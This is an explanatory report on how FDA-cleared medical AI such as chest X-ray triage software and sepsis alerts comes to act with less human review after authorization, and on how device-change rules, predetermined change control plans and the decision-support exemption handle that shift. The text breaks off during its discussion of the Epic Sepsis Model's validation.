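# How medical AI approved to advise comes to act on its own, and how regulators track the change

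## What an authorization covers and how a system gains autonomy afterwards

Medical AI is software that analyzes patients' images, signals or records to detect disease, estimate risk or guide treatment. In the United States, much of it is legally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many such products before companies may sell them. Many entered the market as aids that mark a suspicious area on a scan or calculate a risk score, and a clinician decides what to do.

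The clinician's role can shrink once the product is in use. A new version may do more by itself, a hospital may connect an alert to its ordering system, or doctors may stop looking closely at results that have nearly always been right. The program then makes decisions that a person used to make, sometimes with no new review. Whether this breaks a rule depends first on what the regulator authorized.

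### What the FDA reviews

The FDA evaluates an algorithm for a specific use. As the agency's 2014 guidance on device submissions notes, federal law requires it to judge a device's safety and effectiveness for the intended users, under the conditions of use in the labeling, and to weigh probable benefit against probable risk. A product that is safe when a radiologist checks every result may be unsafe when nobody does, so a review of the checked version does not establish whether the unchecked version is safe.

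Two terms define the conditions an authorization covers. Intended use is the device's general purpose, or its function. Indications for use are narrower and describe the disease or condition the device will diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate, and the patients it is for. For a simple tool the two are the same. A scalpel for cutting tissue, for example, has no narrower indication unless it is meant for a specific task such as removing one type of cancerous cell.

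Under FDA staff guidance, the agency determines a device's intended use from the labeling that the company proposes in its submission. Labeling includes the label and any written, printed or graphic matter that accompanies the product. *Meaning of intended uses*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, defines intended use more broadly as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. Advertising, product design or a salesperson's remarks can all be evidence of that intent. Under a proviso that matters a good deal for AI, a firm's knowledge that clinicians are using its device in a new way does not by itself establish a new intended use.

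This description also covers the human role. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, publishes non-binding guidance that gives its members a common vocabulary. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists what a statement of intended use should contain, including the users, the setting and how the output fits into the clinical workflow. Under this guidance, otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use are distinct devices, so the same code can be two devices if the human role differs.

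Some American rules define a type of product partly by what its human user does. Under eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinical user makes the diagnostic and treatment decisions. The definition of triage software, which alerts radiologists to urgent scans, is stricter. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, it does not remove cases from the reading queue, the list of scans waiting for a radiologist. It runs alongside the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases" (Federal Register, 2020). Because of that role, a company has to report the accuracy of the sorting algorithm and the effectiveness of the triage, for example how much sooner radiologists get to the urgent images. It can sell the software without showing how patients would fare if nobody read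 the rest of the queue.

An authorization also does not guarantee equal results everywhere. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* that clearance of stroke software establishes an authorized intended use but does not show that the product is superior in every hospital or patient group.

### Three routes to market

A company's route to authorization depends largely on whether a similar device is already on sale. In a 510(k) submission, the company compares its device with a legally marketed one, the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For premarket approval (PMA), the route for high-risk devices, the company must show that its device is safe and effective without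 relying on a comparison.

The De Novo route is for first-of-their-kind devices with low or moderate risk. It exists because the law automatically places any device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 in class III, the highest-risk class, however harmless the device is. Through this route, the FDA can move such a device to a lower class on request. The FDA (2026) announced such a move in June for machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images. The software comes with a predetermined change control plan, which is a list of future changes, with test methods, that the agency authorizes in advance.

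A device with a new intended use cannot be cleared through the 510(k) route. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA called findings of a new intended use relatively rare, at about 10 percent of all decisions that a device was not substantially equivalent. It listed some changes that deserve particular attention, including a move from diagnosis to screening, a different patient population, and a different clinical setting, such as home instead of hospital. The list does not name removing the human reader, although "clinical context or setting" is probably broad enough to include it. If the FDA sees a reasonable likelihood that people will use a device for something outside the proposed labeling, and that this could cause harm, it can clear the device with limitations.

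### Advisory and autonomous systems

A human is supposed to judge an advisory system's output before anyone acts on it, whereas an autonomous system's output takes effect without a human judging that case first. Regulators have two scales relevant to this distinction, and they measure different things.

The older scale, in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), concerns the weight of the information. Software *informs* clinical management when its output will not trigger an immediate or near-term action. It *drives* clinical management when the output guides the next test or treatment, which includes triage and aids to diagnosis. It *treats or diagnoses* when people will use the output to take immediate or near-term action. Combined with the seriousness of the patient's condition, this gives four categories of impact, with IV the highest:

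| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The categories are not legal risk classes, and they do not measure how independently the software acts. One category IV example is software that distinguishes between two kinds of stroke so that treatment can start quickly. It would be in the same category whether its output went to a doctor or directly to a drug pump.

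In the 2025 document, IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of independence. A non-autonomous output helps a user who is making a decision. A supervised output can affect care without anyone's approval, but a user is watching and can intervene or stop the device. A conditionally autonomous system acts alone only on certain results. IMDRF's example is software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. A fully autonomous output affects the next clinical step with no user intervention. Only the non-autonomous degree is advisory in the sense above, because the others let at least some outputs take effect before a person has judged them.

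*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical AI agents into three levels. The top level is reserved for systems that run a whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and call on humans only for exceptions. The paper found no current system that fully reaches that level. Regulators would still count a program that issues one kind of diagnosis unaided as autonomous, so whether autonomous medical AI exists depends on the scale used.

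### Effective autonomy

Both of the regulators' scales describe a product as its maker intends it. What happens on a ward needs a separate measure. Effective autonomy is the share of a system's outputs that take effect without independent human judgment, whatever the label:

effective autonomy = outputs that take effect without independent human judgment ÷ all outputs

A signature does not prove independent judgment if the person signing never considered whether the output might be wrong.

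A hypothetical tool illustrates this. It is simpler than DeepHealth's software, which received a 510(k) clearance in September to detect and localize suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The hypothetical tool looks for a dozen urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung, and moves films that show one to the top of the radiologist's queue. Its label specifies that the patients are adults, the users are radiologists, and a radiologist reads every film. In a week it processes 1,000 films and flags 80. The other 920 keep their place in the queue, and the lack of a flag does not mean a film is normal.

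The tool reorders the queue without anyone's approval, so on a very strict count it was never purely advisory. If only its conclusions about the patient count, its effective autonomy at clearance is zero, because a radiologist judges all 1,000 films. It falls in category III of the table because it triages for a critical condition.

Growing autonomy is easy to confuse with performance drift, a change in a model's accuracy over time. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, trace drift to changes in patients, scanners and how diseases present. If a hospital buys new X-ray machines and the tool starts to miss collapsed lungs, its accuracy has fallen, but its effective autonomy is still zero because radiologists still read every image. If the hospital instead keeps the old machines and lets the radiologists go, accuracy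 stays the same and autonomy rises sharply. The two do interact, because the radiologists' readings are also how the hospital would learn that the tool had missed a collapsed lung.

Off-label use is use outside the authorized indications, such as running the tool on children. Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to jobs it was not brought in for, such as when managers start using its flags to rank wards. Either can occur while a human still judges each case. A gain in autonomy can also depart from the label, as when the label specifies that a radiologist reads every film and the radiologist is removed. If the radiologist stays but signs without looking, an inspector could find no departure from the label on paper.

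### Five ways autonomy grows

Each of the following changes starts from the tool as the FDA cleared it. The percentages are invented along with the tool.

The manufacturer releases a **software update** that also writes a preliminary report on each film and posts it to the patient's record at once. Similar products are in development. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a tool from Aidoc that generates preliminary report text from chest X-rays. The designation speeds a developer's dealings with the agency but is not permission to sell. In the invented hospital, a radiologist still signs a final report on all 1,000 films, but the 150 that arrive at night wait until morning. If the emergency doctors treat those patients based on the draft, without examining the films themselves, effective autonomy rises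 from zero to 15 percent.

The code has changed here. Whether the label changes depends first on the manufacturer, which must decide if the new version needs a new submission under the FDA's legal tests for device changes. In its 2014 document, IMDRF listed features that may alter a diagnosis and changes that affect clinical workflow as examples of software changes, and added that some would be significant and others not. A predetermined change control plan would not cover the new feature if it amounts to a new intended use. González and colleagues explain that such plans can cover retraining or compatibility with new equipment, but that a change of intended use still needs a traditional review.

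**A local setting or integration.** The hospital's own technicians link the tool to the electronic record so that a flag for any of the urgent findings automatically orders a CT scan. Staff carry out the order before a doctor has looked at the X-ray. All 80 flags a week, or 8 percent of the tool's outputs, now take effect without a doctor's judgment. The tool's code and label are unchanged, since the new instruction is in another company's software. The degree of autonomy depends on a small detail of the setup. The output is supervised if a doctor is watching the orders and can cancel one before the scan, and autonomous otherwise. The 2014 IMDRF document warned manufacturers that users might configure software in unforeseen ways, but a manufacturer may never hear of this link.

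**A staffing or workflow change.** The department is short of radiologists and decides that routine films taken before surgery or for employers no longer need a reading unless the tool flags them. That covers 400 films a week, or 40 percent. The department, not the software, removes these films from the queue, so the software still fits the triage rule's description. In effect, the department has turned the product into the conditionally autonomous system in the regulators' example, a use its maker never tested. An early, slow-growing tumor is not among the dozen urgent findings, so the tool would not flag it even if it worked perfectly, and the department would now treat the film as normal.

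If the manufacturer had asked to sell the tool for this purpose, it would have had to describe software that diagnoses, and software that diagnoses a critical condition belongs in category IV. But the category depends on the manufacturer's statement, which has not changed, so the tool officially stays in category III. American law leaves a similar gap. Under the regulation in the eCFR, a manufacturer's knowledge of the new arrangement does not by itself give the device a new intended use. A packer, distributor or seller who intends a different use must supply new labeling, but a hospital that only uses the device is not obviously any of these.

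**Growing reliance by reviewers.** This time the hospital changes nothing. Radiologists read the whole queue and sign every report, but after a year in which unflagged films have nearly always been unremarkable, they begin to only glance at them. If that happens with half of the 920 unflagged films, effective autonomy is 46 percent, higher than after the staffing change, though the hospital's records show a human signature on every case. IMDRF foresaw this in 2014 too, noting that a user may become "habituated and over-reliant" and leave inaccurate output unquestioned. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. It is hard to detect from the outside. The obvious statistic is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, but that rate would fall whether the radiologists had stopped checking or the software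 had improved.

Lawmakers or regulators can give a system more autonomy by dropping a requirement for human review or the review of the product itself. A law that allowed software to issue the report on any unflagged film could raise effective autonomy to 92 percent with no change to the code. Exempting the product from FDA review works more slowly. In October 2025 a petitioner asked the FDA to partially exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* lists triage software among them. The agency refused in a letter of April 1, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The exemption would not have immediately changed which films radiologists read, but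 a tool's next version could have reached hospitals without FDA review, so long as it stayed within its device type and met the petition's conditions.

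## FDA rules for changing an authorized device

Companies often change medical software to fix errors, close security holes or add support for new scanners. The FDA does not review every change. The company first decides whether a change is big enough to need a new submission, using a test that depends on how the device reached the market.

### Cleared and approved devices

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), sets out when a change to a device cleared through the 510(k) route requires a new 510(k). According to the text at FindLaw (2025), a company must file one at least 90 days before it starts selling a version with a significant change in design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. A change is significant if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or if it is a major change in intended use.

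An improvement also counts as a change in effectiveness, such as when a retrained model finds many more collapsed lungs. A company that removes a human check cannot avoid filing by arguing that the device's purpose is unchanged, because removing the check could affect safety, which is enough to require a filing.

The FDA has sometimes taken a broad view of intended use. MedTech Intelligence quotes an agency letter about a massager cleared for six operation modes. The company had increased the number to eight, which the FDA called a major change to the device's intended use. The letter is weak evidence of how the agency would treat AI, but by its standard, going from alerting a radiologist to ordering a scan is a much larger change. The regulation also leaves a lot of room for judgment. The FDA describes this flexibility as essential and says only that, as a general guide, major modifications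 likely need its review and minor ones likely do not.

High-risk devices with premarket approval face a broader test under 21 CFR 814.39, which omits the word "significantly." According to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, the company must file a supplement to its original application and get approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, including changes to labeling, performance specifications or principles of operation. A new indication that needs substantial clinical data gets a full review, sometimes with an outside advisory panel. For a significant software change, the company can usually rely on the original clinical data and adds new preclinical tests.

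Some changes may need a new application. The FDA's examples include a design change that causes "a different intended use, mode of operation, and technological basis of operation." Software that changes from advising to acting has a new mode of operation. But the FDA joins the three items with "and," so it is unclear whether a new mode of operation alone would require a new application.

Makers of imaging AI seldom face the broader test. Yuba and Iwasaki (2023), in *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, searched the FDA's product codes in June 2022 and found 69 AI products for detecting, diagnosing or triaging disease. Of these, 65 had come through the 510(k) route, four through De Novo and none through premarket approval. Later versions of a De Novo device can use the 510(k) route. The second version of GI Genius, which helps doctors find growths in the colon,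 did so.

### The steps for software changes

Software has its own guidance on the 510(k) test, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described the decision steps when the agency published a draft in 2016:

1. If the change only strengthens cybersecurity and affects nothing else, it typically does not need a new 510(k).
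2. If the change only returns the device to the specifications of the most recently cleared version, a new 510(k) is most likely unnecessary.
3. If the change could cause or modify a hazardous situation, a new 510(k) is likely necessary.
4. The same applies if the change makes a new risk control measure necessary.
5. It also applies if the change could affect how the device functions clinically.

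A company whose update reduces the human role would have trouble getting past the last three steps. The clinician's review is often the main thing that keeps an advisory tool's errors from harming patients. If the company removes that review, errors that used to be harmless become hazards, and the company needs another way to control them.

The weakness is that the company answers these questions about its own product. If it decides that it doesn't need to file, it documents the change in its quality system, the internal procedures and records that every device manufacturer must keep. A company with an approved device must also report such changes to the FDA periodically. For a 510(k) device, the FDA may not learn of the decision until it inspects the company or reviews a later submission.

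### Predetermined change control plans

These tests are poorly suited to software that its maker expects to retrain repeatedly. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed reviewing changes in advance. According to Yuba and Iwasaki, the proposal sorted updates into changes in performance, data used and intended use. A company would submit the range of changes it expected to make and a protocol for making them.

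Congress put the idea into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the device statute (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code). It covers all kinds of devices, including those without AI. A company does not have to file again for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorized. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get an inadequate product onto the market by promising to fix it later. A device on the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the company to notify the agency or users if the device does not function as intended.

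The law also prevents a series of unreviewed changes from becoming the baseline for other products. A company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission, though the agency does not intend to re-examine then whether each planned change was adequate.

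The FDA's current guidance on change control plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025. Its summary describes the same three-part plan as the December 2024 version, in which the agency explains the parts as follows.

The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a limited number of specific, testable changes. These can be changes to measured performance, such as higher sensitivity after retraining, or to inputs, such as images from another brand of scanner. They can also be "certain modifications related to the device's use and performance," such as tuning the software to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. This last category replaces the 2019 paper's category for changes in intended use, but is not a direct equivalent.

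The **modification protocol** describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The company sets its pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It compares each new version with both the last version and the original, which makes it harder for small losses in performance to add up unnoticed. If a change fails its tests and the company cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change.

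The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the protocol, the false alarm rate must fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If both conditions hold, the company updates the labeling, tells users and releases the new version without a filing.

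Plans are optional. In *Final Guidance*, a January 2025 webinar, the FDA said companies could continue to submit each significant change separately. It also explained that a plan applies to the version of the device it came with, so a company that significantly changes the device outside the plan must file for the new version and establish the plan again.

A plan must specify whether people or software will put each update into effect. In a manual update, someone reviews the retrained model or decides whether to release it. In an automatic update, often called continuous learning, the software changes itself. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that companies define boundaries for them. In a set of slides titled *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, FDA official Paulsen (2024) adds that the agency would likely ask how the company will monitor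 performance across sites and inform users when the labeling changes along with the software. Whether a device updates automatically is separate from whether it acts on patients without a clinician's review. For example, a radiologist may still judge every result from a program that retrains itself every night.

The plan must also specify whether an update will be global, with the same version for every customer, or local, with versions that differ between hospitals or patients. Retraining a model for one hospital can make it perform worse at another, as Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulating AI Adaptation*. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from three American hospitals and tested each model on X-rays from the other two. They scored the models by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it, where 1 is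 perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health scored 0.645 on those from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. After retraining on 5,000 Boston X-rays, it scored 0.883 there, but its score on X-rays from its original hospital fell from 0.835 to 0.691.

Across the six pairings, on average, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 and lowered it at the old one by 0.176. The researchers retrained each model only on films from the new hospital, so a developer who mixed films from both might well have seen a smaller drop at the old one. Still, a global update based on one hospital's patients could make a tool worse elsewhere. Local updates avoid this, but they give each hospital a different model, with its own error rate for clinicians to learn.

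The FDA considers it a deviation if a company does not or cannot follow its plan, but not if the company simply never makes a planned change. In one of the agency's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company therefore needs a new submission, even though the change was in the plan. Going ahead without one would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

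### Whether a plan can cover a step from advice to action

Under the guidance, planned changes must keep the device within its intended use and should generally keep it within its indications for use. In *Small Change*, a post on a law firm's blog, Baumhardt (2025) sees some "wiggle room" on indications because the FDA accepts that certain changes to them may be suitable.

Section 515C does not expressly require changes to stay within a device's intended use. For 510(k) devices, this limit still applies because a device cannot be substantially equivalent to a predicate with a different intended use. For approved devices, the statute's only express condition is that the device be safe and effective without the changes, so the limit depends on the FDA's reading of the law.

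Whether a step from advice to action goes beyond the intended use depends on how the company and the FDA have defined that use. Triage software is the easiest case because the regulation for that device type specifies that the software does not remove films from the reading queue. A plan to let it do so would almost certainly fail. Other devices have looser descriptions. Suppose a program's stated purpose is just to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its maker could argue that the program still does exactly this without the radiologist, and that only the workflow has changed. The IMDRF guidance contradicts this argument because it treats products with different contexts of use as distinct devices, but it is not binding.

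The FDA would have other grounds to refuse a plan to remove the clinician, because a planned change has to be specific and testable and has to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. A company can test a retrained model on stored images, but to justify removing a clinician it would also need to know which errors clinicians had been catching and what would happen to patients if nobody caught them. The FDA asks companies to consider whether database testing is enough to address a change's risks, so a plan could in principle include a clinical study. That study would be hard to specify properly before anyone has used the device.

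The closest example in the guidance concerns software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions. The company wants to sell a version directly to patients, which would analyze a lesion and tell the patient to see a dermatologist if it looked malignant. A clinician would no longer interpret the result. The FDA concludes that this version needs a new submission because it "introduces many new, unconsidered risks" and was not in the plan. The FDA does not say that a plan could never include such a change.

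The ventilator example similarly does not address whether a version that sets the ventilator itself would need a new filing. In the example, a healthcare provider programs the recommended settings into the machine, and the planned retraining improves the recommendations for a group of patients at particular sites. The FDA's other examples suggest that it would want a new filing. For instance, when retraining gives the intensive care software the ability to predict instability before it starts, the company has to file before it can claim this, even though the retraining was in the plan.

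A plan therefore very likely cannot openly turn an advisory device into an autonomous one. But a permitted change can still increase effective autonomy. If the intensive care alarm becomes more reliable, nurses may stop checking the patient's other readings before they act on it.

The problem is harder when a device already has some autonomy. Software might be authorized to report normal films alone when its confidence is high and to send the rest to a radiologist. If its maker retrained it under a plan, the share of films it handles alone could rise from 50 to 70 percent. Its intended use would be the same and its measured accuracy might be better, but radiologists would see far fewer films. The FDA could prevent this by including a cap on the share handled alone in the plan's performance requirements, but none of the examples in its guidance has one.

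### What companies have filed

So far, companies have mostly filed for new features. Wu and colleagues grouped 567 FDA authorizations, the latest from July 2023, into 416 distinct AI devices. Companies had updated 101 of these at least once, but reported retraining the model on new data for only six. The most common update, made to 55 devices, was a new or additional prediction task. Twenty-one devices gained new types of input, and five changed their target population. Wu and colleagues estimate that about 20 percent of devices are updated within two years and 1.4 percent are retrained.

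They suggest that companies have more to gain from marketing new features than from improving an existing model. This is plausible, since retraining needs expensive new data and, at the time, usually a new submission. The figures are too early to show whether change control plans have altered this. Six is also a minimum, because the public documents describe model changes to another 22 devices only vaguely and omit changes that a company judged too small to file.

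The method is more seriously limited for changes in autonomy, because the researchers counted a new authorization as an update only if both versions had the same product code, the FDA's label for a type of device. Software that moved from triage to diagnosis would normally get a different code, so the study would have counted it as a new device. The data do include an update that extended the users of BriefCase, a triage program, from radiologists to medical professionals more generally. The FDA reviewed this update because the manufacturer changed its description of the users. If a hospital had simply given other staff access to the program, these records would not show it.

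When companies do file, they often test the update without any clinicians. Yuba and Iwasaki found eight products that their makers had improved after launch, producing 11 later versions in total. For nine of these versions, the companies tested only the software. For the other two, which both added 3D mammography, radiologists read images with and without the AI. Testing the software alone is a sensible way to check that it works with a new scanner, but it doesn't measure whether clinicians have started to accept its results without checking them. On average, companies filed for the next version 348 days after the FDA had authorized the previous one, which is enough time for such habits to form.

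### The X-ray tool's five changes

The hypothetical chest X-ray tool from the previous section had clearance to move urgent films up a radiologist's queue. Each of the five changes gave it more autonomy, but the FDA regulates them very differently.

| Change | Who makes it | Effective autonomy | New filing needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update posts draft reports at once | Manufacturer | 15% | Yes |
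| Flag automatically orders a CT scan | Hospital | 8% | No |
| Unflagged routine films go unread | Hospital | 40% | No |
| Radiologists only glance at unflagged films | Nobody in particular | 46% | No |
| Law lets software report unflagged films | Legislature | Up to 92% | Only if the manufacturer changes the device or its stated use |

The draft reports need a new FDA submission on almost any reading of the rules. An emergency doctor might rely on a wrong draft to treat a patient at night, which is a new hazardous situation, and writing a report is a new clinical function. The FDA requires a submission even for much smaller changes. In another of its examples, a company has triage software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes, and it retrains the model on the same images to flag collapsed lungs as well. The software still only sorts the queue, but the company has to file because its plan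 did not include the new function. If the drafts came from another company's general-purpose language model, later changes to that model would also raise the question of who had changed the device.

The automatic CT order falls outside these rules because the hospital's technicians built the link. If the manufacturer had included the same link as an optional setting, it would be part of the product's design, and the manufacturer would have to assess it under the FDA's steps for software changes before release. If the supplier of the electronic record sold the link, whether the rules applied would depend on whether the supplier's software was itself a device, and an exemption for decision-support software partly determines that.

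Leaving routine films unread does not change the product, and neither does the radiologists' growing trust in it. The regulation applies to a device that is "about to be" significantly changed, but radiologists become more trusting and less attentive without planning to, and there is no date on which anyone could have filed.

A new law would not require a manufacturer to file either, as long as the product and its labeling stayed the same. A manufacturer that responded to the law by selling the tool as a substitute for the radiologist would be making a major change in intended use and would need to file first.

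The rules respond to who makes a change and pay no attention to how much human judgment is lost.

### Why a hospital's changes escape

The regulation on new 510(k)s applies to a person who must register with the FDA and who is about to change a device that the person "currently has in commercial distribution." A hospital that buys a tool and uses it on its own patients is not distributing it, and usually does not have to register either. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) exempts hospital and clinic personnel whose main responsibility to the consumer is to provide a service "through the use of a previously manufactured device." A radiology department that reads X-rays with purchased software fits this description well.

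The manufacturer has to file for changes that it is about to make itself. Knowing that a hospital has stopped reading films the device did not flag does not count as such a change, but recommending the practice to other hospitals could.

The exemption has limits. A hospital that retrained the model itself would be doing more than using a device made by someone else. If it then supplied its version to other hospitals, it would look much like a manufacturer.

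Congress has also limited the FDA's power over medical practice. Section 396 of the same title of the U.S. Code protects practitioners' authority to use a legally marketed device on their own patients as they see fit, which is why off-label use is generally lawful. The section less clearly protects a hospital's decision to automate, because a policy that no doctor will look at routine films is not a doctor's judgment about a particular patient. The FDA has little occasion to test that question, however, since its filing rule does not apply to the hospital.

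Under a 2022 amendment in the U.S. Code, the FDA can ban a device for a particular intended use and leave it on the market for others. The device is then no longer legally marketed for the banned use, so section 396 does not protect that use. But the FDA must first find substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury, and then issue a regulation. This is a very burdensome way to deal with one hospital's reading policy, and the FDA would have to know about the policy before it could act.

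## Sepsis alerts and the exemption for decision-support software

The rules on changing a device apply only to software that is legally a device. Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives clinicians information or recommendations, and in December 2016 Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a device. A company can sell exempt software without FDA authorization and change it without filing. The exemption is based on the idea that a clinician can check each recommendation and will make the decision.

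Sepsis alerts are a good test of that idea. Hundreds of American hospitals use software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In at least a few, nurses must act when they receive a warning.

### The four criteria

The exemption is part of the 21st Century Cures Act, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of it. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

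1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analyzing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
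4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software that reads scans, including the hypothetical chest X-ray tool, fails the first criterion. So do some programs that only read numbers from a patient's record, because a series of readings can count as a pattern. The FDA (2026) treats one blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings are also a pattern, but vital signs from separate routine visits generally are not.

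The FDA recommends that a company seeking to meet the fourth criterion identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing data. In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program is a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it used or which variables mattered most, even though the decision is not urgent and the doctor gets a list to choose from.

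The fourth criterion requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but the exemption does not depend on anyone doing so. The reviewer can be a registered nurse, since the FDA's definition of a health care professional includes them. A hospital could therefore give a nurse all the information the FDA recommends and still require her to follow the software when she disagrees with it.

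### What changed in January 2026

In its earlier guidance, the FDA (2022) read the third criterion strictly. Software had to offer options instead of one specific answer, and the agency counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific answer. The FDA required options because it thought automation bias was more likely with a single output than with a list. Software for urgent decisions also failed the criterion, because a clinician in a hurry has less time to consider anything else.

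The 2026 guidance relaxes the rule on single answers. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce requirements that may legally apply. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic or predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease. Such software still fails the third criterion, so it remains a device in law, and the FDA could reverse its policy without asking Congress. Apart from the examples, the agency does not explain how to tell when only one option is appropriate, and the company makes that judgment first.

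Lawyers disagreed about how much the revision changed. The law firm Cooley called the updates incremental in the title of *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), while Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered them more than minor and thought it unusual that the FDA had not asked for public comment. Accounts of how the revision treated automation bias and urgent decisions also varied, partly because the version the FDA issued on January 6 contained leftover references to time-critical decisions. The agency deleted them on January 29 to match the rest of the revision.

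The corrected text settles the matter. The FDA kept both concerns but moved them from the third criterion to the fourth:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA will not enforce if only one option is appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | Enforcement discretion for some longer-term scores |
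| Automation bias | A reason to fail criterion 3, and relevant to criterion 4 | Relevant to criterion 4 only |
| Time-critical decision | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4 |

The agency also dropped its statement that a single answer is more likely than a list to cause automation bias. That statement would have been hard to reconcile with the new policy.

The move makes almost no difference for sepsis alerts, because the FDA extends enforcement discretion only to software that meets the other criteria, and software for urgent decisions fails the fourth. The same limit applies in the heart disease example, where a program that predicts an event within the next 24 hours gets no discretion. The FDA's examples of devices also include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician.

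A company could argue that its software warns of sepsis enough hours ahead for a clinician to review the basis for the warning. This argument would probably fail. The examples of time-critical software in the FDA's guidance include a program that uses daily readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital, so the category is not limited to warnings of events minutes away. But the guidance is not binding, and a company can decide that its product is exempt without asking the FDA.

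### The Epic Sepsis Model

According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, at least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and at least 350,000 of them die during their hospital stay. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are common in other illnesses. That is why software that monitors every patient's record is attractive.

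Epic Systems, which makes the electronic health record software that many hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert if the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on the past records of 38,455 hospitalizations, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) cites a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent from the earlier research on admitted patients. The model therefore missed two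 thirds of the patients with sepsis, and seven out of eight patients it flagged did not have it. Combined with the 7 percent sepsis rate, these figures imply that it flagged nearly one hospitalization in five.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began. The model also had a weakness in using antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the alerts to some extent repeated what they knew.

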